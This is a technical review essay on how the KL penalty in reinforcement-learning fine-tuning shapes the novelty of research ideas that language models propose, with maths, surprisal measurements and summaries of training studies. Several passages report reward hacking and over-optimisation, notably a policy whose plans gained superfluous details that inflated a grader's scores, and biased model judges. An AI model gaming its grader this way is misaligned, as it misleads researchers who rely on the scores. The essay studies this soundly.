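If every wording of an idea has the same reward, the log-odds formula also applies to ideas, with idea probabilities in place of text probabilities. This is because the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of the idea's texts, so it multiplies their total probability. The 1,000-to-1 advantage of A over B would then hold however many wordings each idea had.

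If the reward depends on the wording, the formula still works, but it needs an effective reward for each idea:

R(idea) = β · log( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the idea's wordings ),

where the average gives each wording the weight it has in the reference model. R lies between the idea's average reward and its highest, and it moves towards the highest as β gets smaller. Suppose A earns 0.6 in 99% of its wordings, but 0.8 in the 1% that a grader finds especially impressive. At β = 0.04, A's effective reward rises to 0.636, and A leads B by about 1.4 to 1 instead of trailing. About 60% of the policy's texts about A would use the impressive wording. B loses its lead although neither idea has changed.

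Scoring ideas in a standard form, as Gu and colleagues did with their neutral rewrites, should reduce this problem by making the rewards for different wordings more similar.

The penalty can also be split into two parts. The KL divergence over texts equals the divergence over ideas plus the average divergence between the two models' wordings of each idea, weighted by how often the policy proposes that idea. A policy that always proposed B, with the same mixture of wordings as the reference model, would have a divergence of 9.21 nats. If it always used one wording that the reference model uses for B one time in a thousand, the divergence would rise by another 6.91 nats. Measured KL can therefore be large because a policy's style has changed, even if its ideas are as conventional as before.

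Variety is ambiguous in the same way, because a model may vary its sentences while proposing only one idea. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs whose nodes belonged to categories such as birds or fruits. They measured differences in strategy by counting the categories that appeared in each model's answers, and found that token-level entropy, a common measure of how varied a model's text is, did not capture these differences.

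An idea's probability also depends on how broadly the idea is defined. A broader definition includes more texts, so it gives the idea a higher probability and a smaller handicap. Wen and colleagues used a loose test, which required the same research direction and type of contribution, and a stricter one, which also required the same central object and its defining mechanism or organising principle. Even under the stricter test, a proposal for a shared, organised collection of skills matched the paper SkillNet, even though it didn't mention that the paper's skills came from GitHub repositories.

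### Comparison with scientific value

Penalizing improbable ideas more heavily would help correct an unreliable grader if those ideas were usually bad, but it would push the policy in the wrong direction if they were usually good. The best evidence suggests that surprising work is more likely than other work to be either very good or very bad.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, analysed the abstracts of more than two million papers published after the training cutoffs of five open language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a higher value means less predictable text. Under Llama-3-8B, ordinary research articles had a mean perplexity of 9.15. Papers connected with *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25, and retracted research articles averaged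 12.09. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Reviewers were less confident about high-perplexity papers and, when perplexity was measured with some of the models, disagreed more in their ratings of them.

For conference papers, average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03. Award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest. In the arts and humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work tended to appear in the best journals. Improbable ideas are therefore neither better nor worse as a general rule.

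Phrasing probably explains only part of these results. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in the abstracts with synonyms, perplexity settled within half a standard deviation of its original value. But swapping synonyms leaves most of an abstract's structure intact, so the test does not fully separate an idea from its wording. The sample is also highly selected, since scientists had already judged these ideas worth pursuing and most had passed some form of review. A language model's improbable outputs include far more nonsense, and the study cannot show how many of them would be worth a researcher's time.

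The grader's accuracy matters as much as the pattern of value. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the log-odds formula to explain reward hacking: if two outputs have equal reference probabilities and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order, the target distribution favours the worse one. With unequal reference probabilities, the handicap can prevent such an error or cause one. If B's reward of 0.9 is a mistake and should be 0.5, a β of 0.1 correctly keeps A ahead and a β of 0.04 does not. If 0.9 is correct, the smaller β gives the better result, but the penalty is the same in both cases.

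Rewards based on citations may further disadvantage improbable ideas. Zhang and Evans found that, in the natural and social sciences, short-term citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. Within the most prestigious journals, more perplexing papers had fewer early citations. A judge trained on citation counts, like Tong and colleagues' judge, might therefore underrate the most surprising ideas. Those ideas would then have a lower reward in addition to the disadvantage from the KL penalty. A smaller β would reduce the penalty's effect, but it would also give the judge's low score more weight.

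## How improbable are good research ideas to a language model?

The rare ideas in the examples so far had a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Real research ideas seem to be far less probable than that, even to the strongest models. Wen and colleagues needed about 70 bits of guidance to lead Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to the central idea of a typical recent deep-learning paper, which guarantees only that the idea's probability was at least about 1 in 10^21. Training with a KL penalty would favour such an idea only if the penalty were very weak or the reward very large. Studies of published papers suggest that work with a surprising element has more impact on average. But most improbable text is worthless, and the usual measures of novelty are poor at identifying the exceptions.

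### How Priced Guidance works

Sampling cannot measure probabilities this small, because the idea would never appear in the samples. Wen and colleagues instead measure how much help a model needs to reach the idea, using a procedure similar to the game Twenty Questions.

The model under test, the generator, does not see the target paper. It writes a multiple-choice question about the idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and selects an answer. Each selected answer adds its surprisal, in bits, to a running total, so less likely answers add more. The generator keeps writing questions in this way until it submits a proposal. A third model, the judge, decides whether the proposal matches the summary. If the judge accepts it in only two of three evaluations, the total rises by another 0.58 bits.

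Wen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with ResNet, an image-recognition network whose layers learn corrections to their input. The generator's first question is about the field, and it assigns a probability of 0.45 to language processing, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. The guide selects computer vision, which takes 1.74 bits to specify. After three questions and a total of 7.38 bits, the generator produces the right idea.

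The central theorem is that if the answers in a guided run have a total surprisal of K bits, the generator would produce a matching idea without guidance with a probability of at least 2^−K. An answer's surprisal is −log2 of the probability the generator gave it. Suppose the generator runs again without a guide and draws each answer at random from its own stated probabilities. The chance of drawing the same answers is the product of their probabilities, which is 2^−K. With the same answers and the same internal randomness, the generator writes the same proposal. In the ResNet example, this gives a probability of at least 1 in 170. The true probability may be higher, because other sequences of answers could lead to the same idea. When K varies from run to run, the bound is the average of 2^−K.

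Giving the guide full access to the paper doesn't weaken the theorem, because only the guide's choices reach the generator and the bit count includes every choice. The surprisal of a text is the special case of this count in which every question is "which token comes next?" and the guide always picks the token in the original. Questions about the idea take far fewer bits to answer than questions about its wording, which is why GLM 5.3 needed about a tenth as many bits for the idea as for the exact summary.

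In the experiments, the generator works through a fixed map of deep learning with 3,035 topics, then chooses among 11 types of contribution. Later questions cover specific features of the idea or missing keywords. The guide can return to an earlier question, which uses more bits. For the skills paper SkillNet, one run used 11.9 bits to find the research area. By 32.8 bits, the proposal described a reusable library of skills for AI agents, and by 48.2 bits, it described a shared library in which a language model checks the contributions. It passed the stricter of the two tests from the previous section at 64.1 bits, after the guide had confirmed that the missing element was an organised system of skills and relations.

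### The test on 87 papers

The targets were 87 papers that had topped Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a popular list of new machine-learning research, between May and September 2026. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that any of the generators could recall from the title alone. They call the remaining 87 high-quality, although topping the list mainly shows that a paper attracted attention.

Under the strict test, the median was 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 71.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GLM 5.3, the only model with open weights, had a median of 102.4 bits. The leading models differed more on harder papers. Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits to cover 80% of the papers, and Opus 5 needed 141.3.

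An ensemble that picks one of the three leading models at random had a median of only 55.8 bits. It gains because different models do well on different papers, and the random choice adds at most 1.6 bits to the best model's figure for each paper. Some of the gain comes from luck in individual runs. Two runs of Opus 5 had similar medians but could give considerably different bit counts for the same paper, so the figure for any single paper is imprecise.

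A few specific concepts account for much of the bits needed to reach a good idea. Opus 5's successful runs used 72 bits on average, including 15 for the field and type of contribution and 44 for the keyword search. When none of the offered phrases was right, the generator could guess the first two letters of the missing one. About a fifth of the keyword selections needed this help, and they accounted for 45% of the keyword bits. The generator could usually reach the right area in few bits, but its first guesses often missed the concepts that defined the idea.

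Surprisal also depends heavily on post-training. On a separate set of 40 development papers, using the looser test, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 bits for GLM 5.3, which has the same pretrained base. These figures should not be compared with GLM 5.3's median of 102.4 bits on the 87 papers, which came from the strict test; the looser test gave 59.9 bits on those papers. A drop of 47 bits raises the guaranteed probability by a factor of about 10^14. Some of this may reflect better questions and better estimates of the answers' probabilities, rather than a model that is more likely to write such ideas. Still, the result suggests that post-training can make research ideas much more probable, whereas the earlier example assumed that instruction tuning made an idea less probable.

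### What this requires of β

Wen and colleagues do not relate their costs to the KL penalty, but the log-odds formula makes the conversion simple. Suppose that an idea has a surprisal of S nats under the reference model and earns D more reward than everything else the model might write. The target distribution gives the idea half of the total probability when

β = D / S.

Treating the median costs as surprisals gives these break-even values:

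| Generator | Median cost in bits | In nats | Break-even β if D = 1 | Break-even β if D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 55.8 | 38.7 | 0.026 | 0.0026 |
| Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 48.5 | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | 71.0 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

At β = 0.05, the value in the code base that Lambert cites, the median idea under Fable 5.1 would need a reward advantage of 2.4, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.001, which Tong and colleagues used for their idea-writing policies, an advantage of 0.05 would be enough. The transition is abrupt, as in the earlier two-idea example. With a reward advantage of D = 1, the idea makes up one in a thousand of the policy's proposals at β = 0.024 and half of them at β = 0.021.

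These values are probably too strict, because the measurements are upper bounds on surprisal. A better guide or better questions would give lower measurements for the same ideas. For example, the generator had to give every branch of the topic map an equal probability, even if it would otherwise have given some a much higher one. If an idea's true surprisal is lower than measured, the idea breaks even at a higher β.

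The calculation also concerns one particular idea, while researchers would be happy with any good one. If a million ideas were equally good and each had a surprisal of 69.9 bits, their combined surprisal would be 50 bits, and with D = 1 they would break even as a group at β = 0.029. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are. Wen and colleagues similarly note about their results that a model can write excellent text even though any particular excellent text would be extremely improbable.

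A single familiar idea is also improbable. The median idea has only 29.9 bits more surprisal than a familiar idea of 40 bits, and a reward advantage of 1 would offset that difference at β = 0.048. The penalty depends on this difference, but Wen and colleagues measured surprisal only for published ideas, not for the proposals that models ordinarily write.

These figures come from post-trained models working inside a system of questions, maps and retries. A policy that just answers a prompt might assign the same ideas quite different probabilities. Small open models like those researchers have trained to write ideas would probably assign them lower probabilities, judging by the gap between GLM 5.3 and the leading models. But prompts in such training often specify the topic, which makes the task easier. Without the 15 bits for field and type of contribution, Opus 5's average would be about 57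 bits.

The training algorithm can also change the scale of rewards. GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If seven of eight answers tie and the other scores 0.1 higher, the rescaled gap is about 3, the same as if it had scored 1 higher. The raw reward advantage in the table therefore does not apply directly to GRPO. Rescaling can help a rare idea only if the idea appears in a group, which would take about 10^21 attempts at the guaranteed probability for Fable 5.1.

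### Are improbable ideas better?

High surprisal alone doesn't indicate quality. A sequence of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a total surprisal of at least 1,660 bits on average, but no scientific value. Among ideas that scientists thought worth publishing, however, the more surprising ones tend to have greater impact.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers. They looked at the pairs of journals in each paper's reference list and calculated whether each pair appeared together more or less often than chance would predict. They called a paper conventional if its median pair was more common than in at least half of all papers. They called it novel if its most unusual tenth of pairs were rarer than chance. A hit was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. *SciSciNet*, a large open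 database for research on science, repeated the analysis with ten years of citations and a slightly different threshold for novelty:

| Main body of references | Unusual pairs | Hits in the original study | Hits in SciSciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 9.11% | 7.32% |
| Conventional | No | 5.82% | 4.18% |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33% | 6.48% |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05% | 3.55% |

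Papers that added a few unusual combinations to mostly conventional material did best in both datasets. In the original study, the benefit of conventionality peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles, so the most successful papers were very conventional in most respects. Opus 5's results were similar, in that it gave the right field a relatively high probability and a few defining concepts a low one. A good research idea may be improbable mainly because of one or two of its parts.

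Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used a measure closer to surprisal under a language model. They built a statistical model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in next year's papers, and measured a paper's novelty as the surprisal of its actual combination. They applied the model to nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals reached the top 10% by citations, about five times the rate for a random paper. Surprising patents were only twice as likely as random ones to be hits.

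Nobel prize-winning papers in medicine combined keywords in surprising ways, but the combinations of journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees belong to particular disciplines and undervalue work that crosses disciplines.

Novel papers may take years to gain citations. *Change of perspective*, a review of research on cited references, describes a study by Wang and colleagues of papers that cite pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more than three times as likely to reach the top 1% by citations when the researchers counted citations over a long enough period. This agrees with Zhang and Evans's finding that very perplexing papers receive few citations at first.

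Like the perplexity study in the previous section, all of these studies cover only published ideas. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) examined ideas that had not been selected for publication. They had a language model write theories about AI research, asking for accuracy in some cases and novelty in others. They then searched papers from the following six months for evidence about the laws in each theory. When the model relied on its own knowledge, the evidence supported the accuracy-focused laws 88% of the time and the novelty-focused laws 34% of the time. Giving the model relevant papers raised these figures to 90% and 61%.

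The comparison is somewhat unfair to the novel laws, because few researchers had tested them and an untested law may still be correct. The search found relevant evidence for only 34 (4%) of the novel laws written from the model's own knowledge, compared with 45% of the accuracy-focused ones. But asking for novelty lowered the success rate much more clearly than it raised the novelty score. A model judge gave the novel laws only 6.3 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 5.8 for the others.

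Some useful ideas are improbable for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from recent preprints. In 0.8% of the preprints, the researchers had predicted that an effect would be absent. Every model made such predictions less often, and in 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had made one, no model did. Models without instruction tuning were not consistently better, so using one as the reference would not reliably solve the problem. A KL penalty would tend to preserve this gap even if the grader scored predictions of no effect fairly.

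Fair scores from scientists may not favour novelty much either. In the same study, 5,259 authors gave 25,139 sets of ratings to model-written hypotheses about their own papers. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A reward based on these preferences would give novel ideas only a modest advantage to weigh against the KL penalty.

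### How reliable are novelty scores?

Rewarding novelty, or finding out whether training has reduced it, requires a way to measure it. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) calls the validity of existing measures a significant concern. Some researchers test a measure directly, for instance by comparing it with expert assessments. Others check whether it predicts citations, which assumes that novel papers have more impact. A measure validated only by citations cannot then be used as independent evidence that novel papers have more impact.

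*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) tested two scores against novelty tags assigned by experts. A score based on the papers' text was higher for papers with each type of tag, while the journal-pair score from Uzzi and colleagues matched the tags less well. The hit rates above may therefore reflect unusual mixtures of sources more than what experts regard as novel.

Perplexity also matched scientists' judgments in one direct test. When Zhang and Evans asked 11 scientists to nominate surprising and unsurprising papers, the surprising ones had a mean perplexity of 13.20 under Llama-3-8B, and the unsurprising ones had a mean of 9.14. Different language models also ranked papers in nearly the same order. But Bao and colleagues, who also include Evans, found that perplexity did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would consider more novel.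 Counts of unusual phrases, distances between texts and several general-purpose reward models did equally badly.

The two results need not conflict. Zhang and Evans compared papers from opposite extremes, while Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses about the same puzzle, all generated by a language model and probable under it. Perplexity may detect a large difference in novelty across science and still be useless for ranking a single policy's proposals, which reward training requires.

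Language models that act as judges have a different weakness, a tendency to avoid extreme scores. Bao and colleagues found that model judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. The judges also rated hypotheses by language models as more novel than those by the papers' authors, by 7.30 to 6.20 on a nine-point scale for one judge and by 6.67 to 4.36 for another. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference.

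Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same tendency with ideas written by human experts. They asked six leading models to score ideas from 1 to 5 for novelty and compared the results with human scores. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six never correctly scored an idea as 1 or 5. The best model reached 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that averages accuracy over the five levels. The models did much better in their written explanations, where they often named the same overlaps and new elements as the experts. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations after they had reasoned about an idea gave more varied and accurate scores, but its best result was only 25.2 on the same measure.

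Asking a judge to compare two ideas avoids the problem of scores clustering in the middle of the scale, but the verdict can depend on how the question is worded. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, paired highly rated conference papers with ideas from a simple generator. One version of the instructions told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this change altered 55.8% of the verdicts on identical pairs. The labels for which idea was novel rested partly on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel, but the instability does not depend on the labels, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

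Access to related papers helped some judges and harmed others. One judge correctly called an idea novel for combining two concepts, but after receiving separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. This error is particularly unfortunate if high-impact work tends to come from unusual combinations. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of two generators, changing the judge's instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. An apparent gain or loss in novelty after training could therefore come from the wording of the judge's prompt.

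Training on expert ratings gives better results. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on their scientists' preferences. In biology, its choice of the more novel hypothesis matched the scientist's 69% of the time. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though they were judging overall quality, not novelty alone.

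A judge that avoids extreme scores also makes the penalty more restrictive. If a five-point scale is converted to rewards from 0 to 1 and the judge gives only 3s and 4s, the rewards for the best and worst ideas differ by at most 0.25. For the median idea under Fable 5.1, the penalty would then cancel that difference at a β of about 0.005. Rescaling the rewards, as GRPO does, would widen the difference, but it would also enlarge the judge's mistakes by the same factor.

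## What happens when models are trained to propose research with and without the penalty?

In the most direct comparison so far, a small model learned to write better research plans without the penalty. The plans were graded on whether they met requirements drawn from published papers, not on how new their ideas were. Other teams trained with a penalty and still greatly improved the impact that judges expected of the ideas. In another experiment, which may not have used a penalty, a model ended up repeating two simple ideas. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a penalty can slow down how fast a model learns a reward than that it reduces novelty.

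### Research plans graded against rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write a plan for a research goal they were given. Carrying out every plan would have been too slow and expensive, so they built the reward from published papers. A language model read each paper and wrote up to three sets, each containing a research goal, a list of requirements for a good plan and a short reference solution. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the best set and cut its list to ten requirements, which became the rubric. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper.

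The policy saw only the goal, while the grader also saw the rubric. For each requirement, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless expense. A requirement counted as satisfied only if the grader found no fault, and the reward was the share of requirements satisfied. Plans of more than 750 words lost one point, because policies in early experiments had learned to write longer and longer plans.

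To test the penalty, the team trained a policy with 4 billion parameters (Qwen-3-4B) using a 30-billion-parameter model as the grader. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that did not grade plans during training, then applied the rubrics to plans for goals outside the training set:

| Version of the 4B model | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the reference solutions | 3.4% |
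| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.001, 4B grader, 100 steps | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.001, 30B grader, 200 steps | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty, 30B grader, 200 steps | 29.7% |

With the 30B grader, the run with the penalty gained 11.3 percentage points and the run without it gained 17.7. The difference appeared only after some training. Scores on some guidelines, including how specific the plans were, got worse as training continued, but only in the run with the penalty. Goel and colleagues also read some of the plans to check for reward hacking and found no obvious signs of it. The plans from the run without the penalty had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims.

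Reward design affected the final score more than the penalty did. Removing the paper-specific requirements lowered the score by 8.8 points and removing the general guidelines lowered it by 9.9, while adding the penalty lowered it by 6.4.

There are two reasons for caution about the 6.4 points. The margins of error, about 0.9 points on each score, come from resampling the results, so they do not show how much the scores would change if the training were repeated. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, is also questionable. When Goel and colleagues later compared several judges with human experts, Claude agreed with the experts' majority on which of two plans was better only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-5-Thinking agreed 75.3% of the time. Claude was also far stricter than the experts on individual requirements. In the trained model's plans, it rejected 96% of the requirements that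 the experts rejected but accepted only 34% of the ones they accepted.

### Why would such a weak penalty matter?

An effect this large is surprising at β = 0.001. Under the target distribution, even an idea with a probability of 1 in 10^21 would have a handicap of only about 0.05, which is half of one item on a ten-item rubric.

The length of the plans may explain it, because log-ratios add up over tokens and a 750-word plan has roughly 1,000 of them. If training raises the log probability of each token by an average of 0.1 nats, the whole plan has a log-ratio of 100 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then 0.1, the value of one requirement. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would normally make the penalty smaller relative to the reward, but it could still matter when competing plans differ by only a requirement or two.

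The penalty may have discouraged a detailed style of planning more than unfamiliar ideas. This would explain why plans became more specific without the penalty. It would also explain why the difference appeared late, since the penalty has little effect until the policy has moved some distance from the reference model. But the experiment did not separate changes in wording from changes in content, so this remains a guess.

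### Satisfying a rubric is different from being novel

One of the test goals shows how the rubric can work against novelty. The goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation of software tools, using language models' experience of trying to use the tools. Some of the rubric's requirements repeat the goal, such as full automation and the ability to handle many tools. Others describe features that the goal does not mention. The plan should use trial and error to imitate how people learn to use tools, and it should compare consecutive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising.

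A plan that solved the problem in a completely different way could fail these requirements, so a higher score may mean that the policy has become better at reconstructing the published paper's approach. This is a useful skill, since the policy never saw the paper's solution, but it is close to the opposite of proposing something nobody has thought of. Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals. They also suggest that their training may mainly bring out planning abilities the model already had.

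For the human study, the team trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter policy without a penalty, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing its plans with those of the untrained model on 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

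The experts also compared the plans on five specific criteria:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Novelty was not one of the criteria. The study is good evidence that training without a penalty can produce plans that experts find more useful, although more complicated. But the experts did not see any plans from a 30B model trained with the penalty, so the 70% figure does not show that dropping the penalty helped.

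Without the penalty, the 30B grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude's scores no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader's scores for cost and effort improved while Claude's got worse. The team therefore used the version from step 100. They had no matching 30B run with a penalty, so nobody knows whether a penalty would have delayed this over-optimisation or just slowed all learning.

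### Ideas rewarded for expected citations

Tong and colleagues kept the penalty, setting β to 0.001 for the policies that propose ideas. The value of 0.03 in an appendix to their paper was for training the citation-based judge. The policies read the title and abstract of a recent paper and wrote titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups, which the judge then compared in pairs.

After training, three other language models voted on whether the trained policy or its starting model had proposed the better idea. On papers from the same months as the training papers, the 30B policy won 81.5% of the time and the 4B policy won 76.5%. On papers from later months, the 30B policy won 83.0% and the 4B policy won 76.0%. Against ideas from the three voting models, the 30B policy's average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

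One of the training-period papers argued that reinforcement learning may not take a model beyond what its original version could do. In response, the trained policy proposed a bonus for promising lines of reasoning that deviate from the original model's most probable ones. This policy had itself been trained with a KL penalty, and its proposal was a way to counteract the pull towards a reference model. The idea is sensible but not a good example of novelty, because researchers had been working on it for some time.

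The win rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, much of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. When Tong and colleagues replaced their judge with the version from before citation training, the resulting 30B policy still won 73.0% of comparisons with its starting model. Part of what the policies learned may therefore be a style that language models generally rate highly.

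Second, the voting models had the same task as the judge used in training, which was to predict which of two papers would have more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But those papers were not written to score well with a language model, whereas training had optimised the policy's proposals to win this kind of comparison. Nobody carried out the proposed research.

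Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge was only recognising well-known authors, institutions or fashionable topics. One test used 541 pairs of papers in which both were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. Another used 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Citation training improved the judge's accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, which makes it less likely that the judge relied only on such cues. But the tests measured the judge's predictions about existing papers, not the quality of the policy's ideas.

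The study did not include a policy trained without the penalty, and it did not measure the novelty or variety of the ideas. It shows that the reward can still rise substantially under a penalty with β = 0.001, which agrees with the mathematics. In a group of eight, a rare idea that always beats a familiar one has a share of wins about 0.57 higher, which is more than ten times the handicap of a typical published idea under the strongest models at this β.

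A more serious obstacle is that the policy has to write the rare idea before the judge can reward it. One pass through 4,000 papers with eight proposals for each gives 32,000 proposals, with or without the penalty. An idea with a one-in-a-million probability per proposal would have only about a 3% chance of appearing among them, even if it suited every paper, unless training on related ideas made it more probable.

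Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to make the citation reward depend more on the idea. They argue that a judge trained on pairs of abstracts with different goals can rely on popular topics or impressive wording. They therefore extracted a research goal and a description of the idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year and trained a reward model to predict the level from the goal and the idea.

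The reward model picked the correct level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6% of the time. The team trained the reward model on half of the papers and the policy on the other half, to reduce the chance that the policy would exploit memorised examples.

Kale and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the ideas in the published papers, then trained it on the reward with a β of 0.01. They evaluated it by having language models compare each generated idea with the historical idea for the same goal, and gave more weight to comparisons with highly cited ideas. The generated idea did not need to resemble the historical one. The impact rate was 30.66% for the original model, 26.61% after imitation and 51.66% after reinforcement learning.

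Training the model to imitate published ideas made it worse in this study, as it did in the study of research plans. The KL penalty is usually measured from the imitation-trained model. If it was here, it pulled the policy towards a model that performed worse than the original. The policy still nearly doubled its impact rate, which again suggests that a modest penalty need not prevent large gains on a reward. However, expected impact is no better a measure of novelty here than it was for Tong and colleagues.

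Gu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty (β = 0), but they used a reward based on the tastes of individual researchers. Because both the reward and the penalty differ, their policy cannot serve as the missing comparison for either citation study.

### Ideas tested by experiment

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, avoided the problem of unreliable judges by testing each idea in an experiment. A language model implemented each idea by changing one of two working programs, which then ran on a cluster of processors to see whether the idea improved it. The first program trained a small language model from scratch, and the reward was one divided by that model's final prediction error. The second used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the reward was the trained model's accuracy. Ideas that failed to run received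 a reward of zero.

The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy on these rewards. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in the task of training from scratch. But the best idea in each round did not improve in either task. Si and colleagues argue that the best idea matters more for research than the average, because one breakthrough is more valuable than many safe proposals.

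The policy became more repetitive. In the task of training a model from scratch, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of the 128 in the last. One replaced a normalisation layer with a similar one, and the other averaged the model's weights during training. The policy's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Proposals with longer reasoning had more often failed to run, perhaps because they were more complex, so training may have taught the policy to avoid them.

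The reward favored safe ideas. The unmodified program had an error of 3.255, so an idea that changed nothing would earn 0.307. The best idea the team found by another method, described below, had an error of 3.141 and would earn 0.318. Since a failed idea earns zero, an idea this good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn as much on average as one that always runs but changes nothing. In both tasks, the average reward after training was still below that of the unmodified program, so much of the increase may have come from fewer failures rather than better ideas.

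### Did that training use a penalty?

It is unclear whether this training used a KL penalty. Si and colleagues say only that they used standard GRPO, which normally has one. But they ran it on Tinker, a training service whose documentation (Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*) gives a default β of zero and recommends 0.05 as a starting point. It seems more likely that the run used the default and had no penalty, though the default may have changed or the team may have chosen another value.

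If the policy was trained without a penalty, the penalty could not have caused its collapse onto familiar ideas. If it was trained with one, the penalty failed to prevent the collapse and might have contributed to it, but only a second run with a different β could show whether it did. Neither case supports the claim that removing the penalty would have produced more novel ideas.

A penalty might not have helped much either, because the two ideas were already common. Moving their combined share from 51 in 128 to 119 in 128 requires a divergence of only 0.64 nats if all other ideas keep their relative proportions. At the recommended β of 0.05, the penalty for this shift would be about 0.03, less than the 0.05 rise in average reward. The divergence over complete texts would be larger, since the reasoning and wording changed too. The same penalty would lower the reward for an idea as improbable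 as the median paper was for Fable 5.1 by about 2.4.

Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

- They added ideas from the previous round, with their results, to the prompt. This made no significant difference in the early rounds.
- They rewarded longer output, which stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
- They penalised each idea for sharing words with ideas from the previous round. The ideas stayed about as varied as before, and the reward for effectiveness rose, but not markedly faster than in the main run.

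The third result is mildly encouraging, because the policy kept its variety without an obvious loss of effectiveness. But the team stopped these runs early, and word overlap is a poor measure of whether ideas are similar. The penalty also compared each idea only with the policy's own recent output, so a policy could avoid repeating itself and still propose only ideas already in the literature.

### Searching without changing the model

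Evolutionary search worked much better. In each round, a model received ideas that had beaten the unmodified program and proposed new variants that combined their strengths. It also received a random sample of earlier ideas and proposed ideas different from all of them. The share of variants increased over time. The team ran up to ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for the mathematics task and 80 for the other task.

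On the mathematics task, the best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. On the other task, the search cut the time to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search also did better than sampling the same number of ideas independently from the same model.

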